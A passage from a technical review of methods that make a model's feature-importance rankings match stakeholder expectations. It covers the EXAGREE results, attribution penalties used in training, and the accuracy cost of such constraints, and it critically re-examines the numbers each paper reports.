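| Adult Income | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Synthetic | −0.09 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| COMPAS | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| German Credit | −0.15 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| HELOC | −0.30 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −0.24 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.70 ± 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

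### How much the search improves the match

The paper's headline gains, 0.43 and 0.51, are the largest reported averages in the two tables. Each is the difference between the selected model's score and the mean score of all the baselines, including the random ranking, so a bad random draw makes the gain larger. On Give Me Some Credit, the random ranking has a ρ of −0.24, and excluding it would cut the black-box gain from 0.43 to 0.22.

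Comparing the selected model with the original model under the same explainer isolates the effect of the search. By this comparison, the average gain is 0.08 in the black-box test and 0.04 in the white-box test. Only three of the six gains in each test are larger than the margin of error over seeds: those on COMPAS, German Credit and Give Me Some Credit in the black-box test, and those on Adult Income, the synthetic data and COMPAS in the white-box test. EXAGREE can therefore improve a match, but it made little or no measurable difference on half of the datasets in each test. There was also little left to gain where the original ranking was already close to the expected one.

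Some of the reported averages are too high even by the paper's own method. On Give Me Some Credit, the three white-box baselines average 0.25, so the selected model's 0.70 is a gain of 0.45, not the reported 0.51. In the first version of the paper, from November 2024, Li and colleagues gave the selected model 0.76, which would produce a gain of 0.51, so the reported average may be left over from that version.

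Other scores also changed between the versions, although the listed settings are the same. The black-box score on German Credit rose from 0.05 in the first version, slightly worse than the original network's 0.06, to 0.25 in the current one. The white-box score on HELOC fell from 0.81 to 0.69. Both changes are larger than the current margins of error, so a developer should not rely on a single run.

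A higher ρ did not always mean a better match at the top of the ranking. German Credit had the largest black-box gain in ρ, from 0.06 to 0.25, but the model's top quarter of features included only 33% of the expected top quarter, down from 40%. The selected model would therefore have been worse for a lender that tells applicants the main reasons for a decision.

The HELOC result also depends on the metric. The selected network has a ρ of 0.60 but puts only 31% of the feature pairs in the expected order. Without ties, a ρ of 0.60 would require more than half of the pairs to be in the expected order. Many features may have tied importances, or the software may treat ties differently in the two scores.

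None of the baselines chooses a model from the sampled masks. A developer could compute each mask's true ranking and keep the best mask, without the small network, the soft ranks or the 50 parallel searches. The experiments therefore don't show how much gradient search improves on the simple selection described in the previous section. An evolutionary search using exact ranks would be another natural comparison, since a mask has only one number per feature.

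### Changing the explainer instead of the model

Li and colleagues argue that switching explainers on the same network cannot guarantee a better match. That is true, but on three datasets another explainer on the unchanged network came closer to the expected ranking than EXAGREE's selected model did. These scores come from the first version of the paper, in which Li and colleagues reported rank correlations for more explainers:

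| Dataset | Selected network, permutation importance | Original network, best other explainer |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.25 | 0.38 (input gradient) |
| HELOC | 0.60 | 0.86 (integrated gradients) |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.80 | 0.99 (input gradient) |

The difference is even clearer in the white-box test. On the unchanged logistic regressions, LIME, input gradients and integrated gradients all had a ρ of 0.99 or 1.00 on every dataset, while the models that EXAGREE selected scored between 0.69 and 0.99. Input gradients score this high because the gradient for each feature in a logistic regression is its weight multiplied by a factor shared by all features, so ranking by gradient gives the order of the weights.

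The lender could therefore solve the white-box test's problem by showing the officer the weights. Permutation importance ranks the features differently because it also depends on how much each feature varies. Suppose income and payment history are uncorrelated, with weights of 0.9 and 0.6 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. Income has the larger weight, but a change of one standard deviation moves the score by 0.45 for income and 0.60 for payment history, so permutation importance ranks payment history first. A mask that multiplies income by 1.5 raises income's effect to 0.675, which moves income to first place. The lender would then be using a different model, which would decide some applications differently, only because the two explainers measure different things.

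Li and colleagues consider a stakeholder who sees only a post-hoc explanation, for example in a compliance report, and not the model's weights. Even then, adding the weights to the report would be simpler and safer than replacing the model.

This means that the expected ranking and the explainer need to measure the same kind of importance, not that a developer should pick whichever explainer gives the best match. A real credit officer who says how much each feature helps predict default is describing something closer to permutation importance than to the size of a weight. EXAGREE might perform better or worse with rankings of that kind, but these tests can't show which.

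### What the faithfulness score measures

The paper presents the white-box results as gains in both plausibility and faithfulness, but the two scores are identical in this test. Li and colleagues measure faithfulness by comparing the selected model's explanation with the weights of the original logistic regression, which are also the expected ranking. A faithfulness score should compare the explanation with the selected model's own weights.

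Suppose, for example, that the original regression ranks income first, payment history second and loan size third, but a credit officer expects payment history first and income second. EXAGREE finds a regression whose weights follow the officer's order. The explanation reports this order correctly, which makes it both fully plausible and fully faithful to the new model. The paper's faithfulness score is still only 0.5, because the original model ranked the first two features in the opposite order. If the lender instead showed the officer the original model's ranking, the score would rise to 1, even though that ranking would be wrong for the model in use.

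The same definition produces the paper's trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. Li and colleagues prove that no explanation can maximise both if the expected ranking differs from the original model's, since one ranking cannot match two different ones. But if faithfulness is measured against the selected model, both can be perfect whenever a model within the tolerance has the expected ranking, and the search is meant to find such a model.

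In the test with random preferences, the correlations between the expected rankings and the original weights ranged from −0.30 to 0.79. Li and colleagues plotted the sampled models and found a clear frontier between the two scores, along which EXAGREE moved towards the stakeholder's ranking. With the label corrected, the plots show how close a model's ranking can stay to the original model's as it approaches the expected one. This information is useful to a lender who wants to change an approved model as little as possible, but it is not evidence about faithfulness.

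Li and colleagues also report two scores that measure how much predictions change when features are disturbed, one for the features the explanation ranks highest and one for those it ranks lowest. If the explanation is good, disturbing the high-ranked features should change predictions a lot and disturbing the low-ranked ones should change them little. On every dataset, both scores were within 0.01 of those for permutation importance on the original model, so they don't show a meaningful gain in faithfulness either.

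One advantage of EXAGREE over changing only the explanation is that it computes the final attributions on the selected model, so the ranking describes that model as far as permutation importance can. The developer still has to test the ranking against that model.

### Larger tolerances and subgroups

To test whether a higher tolerance improves the match, Li and colleagues ran EXAGREE on the synthetic dataset with tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. They compared the expected and actual lists of top features at several lengths. As the tolerance rose, more of the expected features appeared in the list and more had the expected rank, for both kinds of reference model. The two metrics that include signs gave mixed results for the logistic regression. For the neural network, both improved between 5% and 20%, but the one that combines sign and rank did not improve at 10%.

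A larger Rashomon set contains all the models in a smaller one, so the best attainable ρ cannot fall when the tolerance rises. The other metrics can fall because the optimiser mainly maximises ρ. Li and colleagues suggest a larger set does not always contain a wider range of attributions. For the sign metrics, a simpler explanation is that permutation importance has no direction to match. The test covers only one artificial dataset, and a 20% rise in log loss would be hard to justify in most applications.

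The subgroup tests used the three datasets that record gender: Adult Income, COMPAS and German Credit. On each, Li and colleagues measured how well the explanations for men and for women agreed with the logistic regression's weights. The gap in agreement between men and women was smaller for the selected model than for the original regression on all three datasets, and the main reported reduction was 0.28. Li and colleagues describe this result as surprising because reducing the gap was not an optimisation goal.

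The EXAGREE paper calls this a gain in fairness, but the gain concerns only the explanations. Explanations can match the expected ranking equally well for two groups while the model rejects far more qualified applicants in one of them. EXAGREE changes the model, so it may also change each group's error and approval rates, which a lender would have to measure separately.

### The interface and the missing stakeholders

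EXAGREE's language-model interface uses Google's Gemini to turn written preferences into a ranking or a set of rough weights. In the demonstration, a user describes the relative importance of five features in the synthetic dataset. The neural network's ranking has an agreement score of 0.49 with these preferences. The user is not satisfied, so EXAGREE searches for a better model and finds one that scores 0.52, which Li and colleagues describe as a 6% improvement.

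A rise of 0.03 is small, and the margins of error in the main tests are often just as large. The features are also artificial, with names like "gauss_0", so nobody could have expert knowledge about them. The demonstration shows that the software runs from start to finish, but not that the interface captures what people mean. A language model can turn a sentence such as "income matters, but less than people think" into the wrong ranking, so the program should show the user the ranking for confirmation before starting the search.

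In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues claimed that the more two stakeholders disagree, the greater the chance of finding a model that suits the dissatisfied one better than the current model. Their proof shows only that the dissatisfied stakeholder's score has more room to improve. Whether a better model exists depends on the tolerance and the data, and a ranking far from the current one may be especially hard to reach because some swaps are impossible within that tolerance.

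No doctor, credit officer or other stakeholder took part in the experiments, so it is unknown whether people would notice the improvement, trust the selected model more or make better decisions with it. Li and colleagues call the work a pilot study and list applications in real scientific settings, with human participants, among the next steps. They also suggest better ways to sample the Rashomon set and to sort attributions, and a more capable interface for people without technical training. In the first version, they also suggested search methods that don't need gradients and a more complete set of agreement metrics.

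## Training with a penalty on unexpected explanations

EXAGREE can only rescale the inputs of a finished model. A developer who controls the training can let every weight adapt instead, by adding an agreement penalty, a term that grows as the model's attributions depart from what a stakeholder expects. Training then minimises

prediction loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Researchers designed most of these penalties to stop models from using misleading features, so matching a full ranking takes some adaptation.

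### Penalising features that should not matter

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised input gradients, the slopes of the model's output. A person first marks the features that should not affect the prediction. Let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if feature j should be irrelevant in case i and 0 otherwise. With yᵢₖ equal to 1 if case i belongs to class k, and ŷᵢₖ for the model's probability of that class, the loss is

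−Σᵢ Σₖ yᵢₖ log ŷᵢₖ + λ₁ Σᵢ Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ · ∂/∂xᵢⱼ Σₖ log ŷᵢₖ)² + λ₂ Σₘ θₘ²

The new λ₁ term sums the squared slopes for the marked features, so training flattens the model in those directions. The other terms are the usual cross-entropy loss and a common penalty on large weights θ.

Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features rather than enlarge those of relevant ones. Even an important feature should have a small gradient far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be. The method can therefore push a feature marked as irrelevant to the bottom of a ranking, but it cannot set the order of the unmarked features.

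Researchers tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level the network reached on normal digits.

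Another dataset combined iris flower measurements with breast cancer data, so that either group of features could predict the label. A network trained without the penalty was 92% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 81% when the researchers removed the iris features from the test cases. When they penalised the iris features in training, the network was about equally accurate with and without them.

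Ross and colleagues prefer to mark features separately for each case, because a feature may matter only in some cases. Marking each image can be a lot of work, but in a loan table, a credit officer can mark a whole column at once.

In two-class problems such as loan default, summing over the classes makes the slope in the λ₁ term equal to (1 − 2p) times the slope of z, where p is the predicted probability of default and z is its log-odds. An applicant with a predicted risk of 50% therefore adds nothing to the penalty, however much the model uses the marked feature, while an applicant at 95% adds 81% of the squared slope of z. Lenders care most about borderline applicants, so they would do better to penalise the slope of z directly.

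The same penalty can also produce varied models without annotations. Ross and colleagues trained a model, marked the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trained again, and repeated this until accuracy fell or the explanations stopped changing. In a toy task with two equally good rules, ordinary training found the same rule from every random start, and one round of this procedure found the other. A developer could use the procedure to find models that new random starts miss, then select among them.

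### The cost of differentiating an explanation

Training with a gradient penalty needs second derivatives. Suppose the penalty is (∂f/∂x)², the squared slope of the output f. To reduce it, gradient descent has to know how each weight θ changes that slope:

∂/∂θ (∂f/∂x)² = 2 · ∂f/∂x · ∂²f/∂θ∂x

The software makes one backward pass through the network to get the input gradient and another through that calculation, which takes extra time and memory. Ross and colleagues' networks used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs unchanged. The formula still works for these units because the slope is a sum of products of weights, but it leaves out the effect of a weight change that switches a unit on or off.

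Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, avoided second derivatives by using a different explainer, contextual decomposition. It splits the network's output, layer by layer, into a part β that comes from a chosen group of features and a remainder. This happens during the forward pass, so ordinary training can handle it. The penalty is

λ Σ |β − target|

summed over cases and feature groups, with a target of zero for groups that should not matter. Rieger and colleagues compared it with the gradient penalty and with a penalty on expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines.

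| Test | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Expected gradients | Contextual decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with grey squares, accuracy | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| Digits with misleading colours, accuracy | 0.2% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 31.0% |
| Skin cancer images without patches, F1 score | 0.56 | 0.46 | not tested | 0.61 |
| Seconds per training pass, grey squares | 4.7 | 11.2 | 17.8 | 17.1 |
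| Peak memory, grey squares | 0.027 GB | 0.046 GB | 0.046 GB | 0.068 GB |

All three penalties worked on the grey squares, which are separate from the digits. The colours were harder because they cover the digits. Rieger and colleagues penalised the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape, and the network still reached only 31% accuracy.

In the skin cancer data, about half of the benign images contain a coloured patch and none of the cancerous ones do. The penalty on the patches raised the F1 score, which balances missed cancers against false alarms, from 0.56 to 0.61. Leaving the images with patches out of the training data gave 0.59, so most of the improvement did not require a penalty. The gradient penalty scored only 0.46, perhaps partly because of limited tuning, since memory restricted it to batches of 16 images.

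The paper describes contextual decomposition as often far faster than gradient penalties, but on the grey squares it was slower and used more memory. It has the advantage when a developer freezes the early layers of a large network and trains only the last ones. A loan model with 20 features is usually small enough that second derivatives are practical to compute.

Rieger and colleagues also used a penalty to raise the importance of race and its interactions with other features in networks that predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share wrongly flagged fell from 47% to 39% for black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants. Hiding race from the model gave rates of 44% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. A lower rank for race may not make error rates more equal, so someone who expects race to rank last because they want a fair model should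 check those rates too.

### Attribution priors

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) calls such terms attribution priors and introduced expected gradients to make them practical for more complicated explainers than the plain gradient. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, begin with a version that comes close to using a global expected ranking:

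prediction loss + λ Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − m‖₁

Here φ(xᵢ) is the list of attributions for case i, m is a list of expected importances, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences.

Weinberger and colleagues think people rarely know m, so they learn it with a second, smaller network that predicts each feature's importance from background facts about that feature. For a gene, these facts include whether it regulates other genes and how strongly it connects to them. Training alternates between the two networks, so the main model's feature importances move towards the predicted ones while the predictions adjust to the main model.

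On 1,742 samples with 12,326 genes, this reduced the error in predicting a marker of Alzheimer's disease from 0.78 to 0.67. When the researchers replaced the background facts with random noise, the error was 0.82, so the gain depended on real information about the genes. On data from 217 patients, the error in predicting how leukaemia cells respond to a drug fell from 0.94 to 0.79, compared with 0.92 when the researchers used noise. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights reduced the two errors to 0.74 and 0.84. With standard errors of about 0.13 and 0.07, the advantage over that simpler method is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that an agreement penalty doesn't always reduce accuracy, especially when data are scarce and the expectation is sound.

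A lender could put a credit officer's expectations into m, but the formula needs a size for each feature's attribution, and the officer has given only an order. The formula also compares signed attributions for single cases with one fixed number. If income raises the predicted risk by 0.1 for one applicant and lowers it by 0.1 for another, it is equally important to both predictions, but a target of 0.1 penalises only the second. Averaging absolute attributions over many applicants before comparing them with m would solve the sign problem.

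### Penalising whole regions of evidence

Gradients describe the effect of small changes. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, hide whole regions of an image and measure how the prediction changes. They divide each image into 50 regions and give any set of regions S the score

F(S) = p(y | only S visible) + 1 − p(y | S hidden)

where p is the model's probability for the correct class y. A high score means that S is enough for the prediction and that the prediction suffers without it. A greedy search takes the region with the highest score, adds whichever region raises the score most, and continues for up to ten regions. The result is a ranking of regions.

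A person supplies an outline of the object, and two penalties apply to regions that overlap it too little:

- **Deviation loss:** if the top-ranked region is outside the outline, the penalty is that region's score.
- **Redundancy loss:** for each later region outside the outline, the penalty is the amount by which adding it raised the score.

The total loss is the prediction loss plus 0.5 times each penalty. Chen and colleagues apply the penalties only at every tenth training step, and only to images that the model classifies correctly with more than 75% confidence. They treat the ranking as fixed during the update and differentiate only the predictions on partly hidden images, which avoids second derivatives. The search takes the most computation, because a plain greedy search for ten of 50 regions scores up to 455 sets and needs two predictions for each.

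They tested three image models on Saliency-Bench, a set of photographs with object annotations, and ImageNet-S, which has 919 categories and detailed object masks. As two controls, they used the same outlines to either blank out or replace the backgrounds of training images, and trained without the attribution penalty. The table gives the result of the better control.

| Dataset | Model | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Best background control | Subset penalty |
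|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench | CLIP | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 65.4% |
| Saliency-Bench | ViT | 53.8% | 53.6% | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Saliency-Bench | ResNet-101 | 41.2% | 55.7% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-S | CLIP | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.6% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-S | ViT | 79.1% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet-S | ResNet-101 | 70.3% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 73.1% |

The subset penalty improved on ordinary training in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 14.7 points. But the best background control beat the penalty in three of the six, so a large part of the gain comes from information about the object's location rather than from constraining the explanation.

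Chen and colleagues also checked whether the models' attributed regions overlapped the objects. For ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench, the overlap rate rose from 45% to 56%. It rose by less than two percentage points for the other two models on that dataset. Training with an explainer can improve only that explainer's output, so they repeated the check with explainers not used in training. The overlap rate rose in five of six comparisons.

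In a smaller test, an AI agent had to tap the right button on an Android phone. The penalty raised its success rate from 84.6% to 89.2% in a single training run. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 tasks, in which case the gain would be three more correct taps.

An outline shows where the evidence should be but does not rank the regions inside it. For tabular data, a developer could treat each feature as a region and a stakeholder's top-k list as the outline. The developer could then hide a feature by replacing its value with one from another case. This adaptation is untested. It could move the expected features into the top k but would not put them in order.

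### Penalties that use no expected ranking

Some penalties shape explanations without anyone's input about the features. Saadallah (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models*, adds two terms to the loss of a boosted-tree model. One is the entropy of the SHAP values, which is low when a few features get most of the attribution. The other is the average difference between the SHAP values of different cases, and penalizing it should make explanations more stable.

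Entropy does not depend on which features have the largest shares. If three features have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80 whether the largest share belongs to payment history or to loan size. The penalty can therefore widen the gaps between features in a ranking that a stakeholder rejects.

On five regression datasets, average entropy fell from 1.17 to 1.12 and prediction error from 11.78 to 11.45. Stability was slightly lower than the ordinary model's, at 0.63 against 0.64, and it also fell slightly on five classification datasets, from 0.865 to 0.860. Saadallah presents the work as a first exploration and doesn't explain how the boosting algorithm gets the gradients of the SHAP terms, which a developer would need to know to reproduce the method.

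Schwarzschild and colleagues train a neural network so that two explainers agree with each other. They call the method PEAR and use input gradients and integrated gradients, with soft ranking in place of exact ranks. Let s be the Spearman correlation between the two explainers' attributions for a case, and r the Pearson correlation, which uses the raw scores. With the sign that rewards agreement, the loss is

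(1 − λ) × prediction loss − λ × (μs + (1 − μ)r)

where μ, usually 0.75, balances the two correlations. The paper prints a plus sign before the second λ. Minimising that version would make the explainers disagree, so anyone implementing PEAR from the formula should change the sign.

With λ = 0.5 on California housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two explainers put in the same order rose from 87% to 96% on unseen cases. Agreement also rose between explainers not used in training. It went from 56%, barely above the chance level of 50%, to 79% for LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a case.

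The accuracy cost varied between datasets. The last column shows the relative increase in the error rate.

| Dataset | Linear model | Network, no penalty | Network, λ = 0.5 | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 11% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 7% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable as long as the network beats a linear model. Under a stricter 5% tolerance on the error rate, only the Bank Marketing network would pass. The choice of μ also affects accuracy. With only the Pearson term, accuracy on the California data fell to 80.3%, below that of the linear model.

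To test whether the explainers had reached agreement by becoming uninformative, the researchers doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often at least one random feature appeared among the top five. The rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on the Electricity data and from 43.1% to 0.1% for SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing. On the California data, it rose for five of the six explainers, with SHAP going from 8.7% to 20.4%. The researchers conclude that training with PEAR does not corrupt explanations, but the evidence supports this for only two of the three datasets.

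PEAR also made the networks closer to linear. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the two explainers measure the same slopes. Schwarzschild and colleagues fitted linear functions to the network's output on random slices of the Electricity data, and the fit improved as λ rose. An ordinary penalty on large weights improved the fit by a similar amount but hardly changed the agreement between explainers, so greater linearity alone does not explain PEAR's effect.

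### Replacing an explainer with the expected ranking

Two explainers can agree on a ranking that makes no sense to a credit officer. Replacing one of them with the officer's ranking turns PEAR into a stakeholder objective:

(1 − λ) × prediction loss − λ × ρ(soft ranks of ā, expected ranking)

where ā lists each feature's mean absolute attribution over a batch of cases. This is an adaptation that Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test. It drops the Pearson term because the officer supplied an order and not sizes.

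PEAR compares explanations case by case, whereas this version first averages attributions across applicants, because a global ranking does not have to hold for every applicant. Suppose payment history has attributions of 0.5 and 0.1 for two applicants, and income has 0.2 and 0.3. The averages are 0.30 and 0.25, so payment history ranks first overall, as the officer expected. A case-by-case penalty would still push the model to change how it treats the second applicant, because income ranks above payment history in that case.

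Averaging over a small batch gives noisy ranks, especially for features of similar importance. Larger batches or a running average reduce the noise. If the explainer is the input gradient, the features also need comparable scales. For example, the slope per dollar of income is tiny compared with the slope per missed payment, even when income matters more. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's standard deviation corrects this.

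The penalty should ideally use the same explainer as the final agreement score. If the lender trains with gradients but reports permutation importance, training improves only a proxy for the reported score. PEAR's gains for LIME and SmoothGrad suggest that effects can carry over to other explainers, but those gains are in agreement between explainers, not with a fixed ranking.

### Penalising pairs in the wrong order

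Computing a correlation requires a full ranking, but a stakeholder may have stated only a few comparisons. Fouladi and Rahmani (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization*, penalise violations of such comparisons one pair at a time. Their method, IGBO, stores the comparisons as a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows connect pairs of features and no chain of arrows leads back to its start.

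IGBO scores each feature by its integrated gradient divided by the sum of all the features' absolute integrated gradients. For time series, it also accumulates the attributions over time. Suppose feature a should outrank feature b, and let d be a's average score over a batch minus b's. The penalty for the pair is

max(ε − d, 0) + max(d − δ, 0)

which is zero when a leads by at least ε and at most δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.30, for example, a model that gives payment history 0.25 and income 0.28 has d = −0.03 and a penalty of 0.08. Outside the permitted range the penalty has a steady slope, so it needs no soft ranks. It also leaves alone any pair on which the stakeholder had no opinion.

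The margins have to be small if there are many features. If importances are shares that add up to 1, and ten features are strictly ordered with an equal minimum margin ε between neighbors, the smallest possible importances are 0, ε, 2ε and so on up to 9ε. These add up to 45ε, so ε can't exceed about 0.022. With 20 features, it can't exceed about 0.005.

#### Errors and choices in the definition

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the arrows. They point to the more important feature in the description of the graph and in the penalty formula, but to the less important one in the rule for building the graph from data. A developer who used that rule with the formula as printed would train the model towards the reverse of the expected order. Training on two features with a known order would quickly reveal the mistake.

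In Fouladi and Rahmani's experiment, the graph comes from the scores of another model, the teacher, although they describe it as domain knowledge. They add an arrow when one feature's average score in a batch exceeds another's with an estimated probability above a threshold, such as 70%. This probability reflects sampling noise, not an expert's confidence. Suppose the difference between two features' scores has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across cases. The probability is 61% in batches of 32, which is too low for an arrow, but 81% in batches of 320, so the same difference becomes a constraint.

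The scores also keep their signs, so a feature with a large negative score ranks low. If the average scores are −0.5 for debt, 0.3 for payment history and 0.2 for income, debt ranks last even though it has the largest effect. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out when averaged. In a linear model whose inputs are spread symmetrically around the baseline, every feature has an average score of zero, whatever its weight. A lender who wants to match an expected ranking should use absolute attributions and put any expectations about direction into a separate penalty.

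#### Combining gradients that conflict

IGBO does not add the penalty to the loss with a fixed weight. At each step it computes g₁, the gradient of the prediction loss, and g₂, the gradient of the penalty. If their dot product is zero or positive, the model moves against λg₁ + (1 − λ)g₂. If it is negative, reducing one objective tends to raise the other, so IGBO removes from each gradient the part that lies along the other:

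λ(g₂ − (g₁·g₂/‖g₁‖²)g₁) + (1 − λ)(g₁ − (g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖²)g₂)

Suppose g₁ is (1, 0) and g₂ is (−2, 1). Their plain average is (−0.5, 0.5), and a step against it would raise the prediction loss. With λ = 0.5, the rule gives (0.1, 0.7), and a small step against that direction reduces both objectives.

A λ near 1 favours accuracy when the gradients agree, but favours the feature order when they conflict. Swapping λ and 1 − λ in the second formula would give λ the same meaning in both cases.

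Another limitation for the constrained problem is that the rule selects steps meant to improve both objectives, not to trade accuracy for a better match. At a well-trained reference model, g₁ is close to zero, so IGBO stops there even if the lender would accept a 5% higher loss. To use that tolerance, a developer would have to follow g₂ alone while the loss is under the limit.

#### The experiment

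Fouladi and Rahmani tested IGBO on one artificial regression task with ten features and 1,000 training cases. They trained a neural network as the teacher, took the feature order from it, and then trained two linear models, one with IGBO's order penalty and one without. The validation error was 292 with IGBO and 1,004 without it. The order penalty was almost the same for both models, at 0.0005 with IGBO and 0.0004 without, so IGBO did not improve the match with the teacher's order.

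A baseline that had not finished training is a more likely reason for IGBO's better predictions than the one Fouladi and Rahmani give, that the expected order guides training. Both models are linear, and no linear model can have a lower training error than an ordinary regression that has finished training. If the linear models used the teacher's optimiser settings, each weight could move by only about 4 during the run, while the target function implies slopes of roughly 10. The experiment therefore shows neither that IGBO enforces an order nor that it improves accuracy. Pairwise penalties remain a sensible design for partial rankings, but they need a test with an order from real experts and a fully trained baseline.

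### Keeping the loss within the limit

None of these penalties guarantees that the finished model meets the accuracy limit. The simplest way to enforce the limit is to train one model for each of several values of λ and then select from them as from any other pool. Suitable values depend on the units of the penalty. Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most experiments, and Rieger and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 10,000, so it makes sense to start with powers of ten. The developer can then try finer steps between the largest λ whose model met the limit and the smallest whose model did not.

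Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the prediction loss are about equal. In their tests, setting λ₁ ten times too high or too low made little difference. They had good reason not to rely on validation accuracy, because their validation data contained the same misleading patterns as the training data. A lender who suspects such a pattern should measure the loss on cases without it, perhaps from another period or region. Otherwise the limit could exclude models that avoid the misleading feature.

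A sweep takes many training runs. The alternative is to adjust a multiplier during a single run, as Ramirez and colleagues recommend for constrained training in general. The developer starts from the reference model and minimises D + wL, where D is the disagreement, L is the prediction loss and w is the multiplier. After each check against the limit τ, the multiplier changes to

w ← max(0, w + η(L − τ))

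where η sets the size of the adjustment. With τ = 0.420 and η = 10, a loss of 0.440 raises w from 1.0 to 1.2, which gives accuracy more weight. If the loss then falls to 0.410, w drops to 1.1 and the model can spend more of its tolerance on agreement.

The checks should use the selection set, since a network can meet the limit on its training data but exceed it on other cases. The loss will usually swing above and below the limit for a while, so the final weights may not be the best. Saving the model at every check lets the developer choose the version with the highest exact ρ among those that pass.

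The chosen version's final loss and exact ρ are then measured on the test set, and it helps to compute ρ again with a second explainer that the penalty did not use. If ρ has risen with input gradients but not with permutation importance, training may have changed the model's slopes without much changing which features it relies on.

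## What agreement costs in accuracy

Matching an expected ranking can leave a model's accuracy unchanged, raise it or lower it, depending on the expectation and the data.

Matching the expected ranking has little or no effect on accuracy when models with different rankings fit the data about equally well. For example, when two features are strongly correlated, reversing their order adds almost nothing to the loss, as the two-feature formula showed. Agreement improves accuracy when the expected ranking is right and the training data are scarce or misleading, because the ranking adds information that the data lack. It reduces accuracy when the expected ranking contradicts a real pattern in the data.

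Any improvement from a constraint appears only on new cases. The constraint cannot lower the minimum loss on the training data, because an unconstrained search also covers every model that satisfies the constraint.

### Why a constraint can improve accuracy

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, prove a result that shows how these outcomes arise. It concerns models that sort cases into two classes. Let H be the class of models, and let Hₛ contain the models in H whose explanations violate the constraint by at most s on average. Training picks the model in Hₛ that makes the fewest errors on n labelled cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, that model satisfies

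error on new cases ≤ lowest error in Hₛ + 2Rₙ(Hₛ) + 2√(ln(4/δ)/(2n))

Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels on n cases, and so how easily it overfits. The result assumes that the labelled cases are independent draws from the population of interest. This simplified form also assumes that the developer can check the constraint on unlimited further cases. The result does not assume that the constraint is correct.

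Without the constraint, H replaces Hₛ. The constraint can only raise the lowest error, since Hₛ may exclude the best model, and can only reduce the complexity. With few labelled cases, the lower complexity may matter more than the higher error. As n grows, the complexity of both classes approaches zero, leaving only the rise in the lowest error. In this limit, the constraint increases the error unless Hₛ contains a model as accurate as the best one in H. Pukdee and colleagues give the benefit in this limit as zero, which is correct only if Hₛ contains such a model.

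The constraint can specify rank, for example by requiring a larger gradient for one feature than for another. Pukdee and colleagues do not calculate how much a full ranking would reduce the complexity, but this can be done for linear models. The table assumes 20 independent, normally distributed features on the same scale and a cap on the overall size of the weights. Because complexity is inversely proportional to the square root of the training set size, each reduction has the same effect on the complexity term as a larger training set.

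| What the expert states | Complexity, relative to no constraint | Equivalent increase in labelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Order of importance | 0.84 | 1.4 times |
| Direction of every effect | 0.69 | 2 times |
| Order and directions | 0.24 | 17 times |

A ranking alone helps little because a model that can still choose all 20 signs can fit random labels almost as well as before. These figures are upper limits on the error, so they are only a rough guide. But they suggest that a doctor who supplies a correct ranking without directions should not expect a large gain in accuracy.

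### Clinicians' expectations about prostate cancer

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* measures how constraining a model to match clinicians' expectations affects its accuracy at many training set sizes. The constraints cover the direction of effects but not their rank, so a model can satisfy all of them and still rank the features in any order, or even ignore some features.

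The data come from the National Cancer Database, an American registry. They cover 85,432 men who were diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 or 2005 and had surgery or radiation therapy. The models used 23 features to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. Of these patients, 74.9% were alive at that point.

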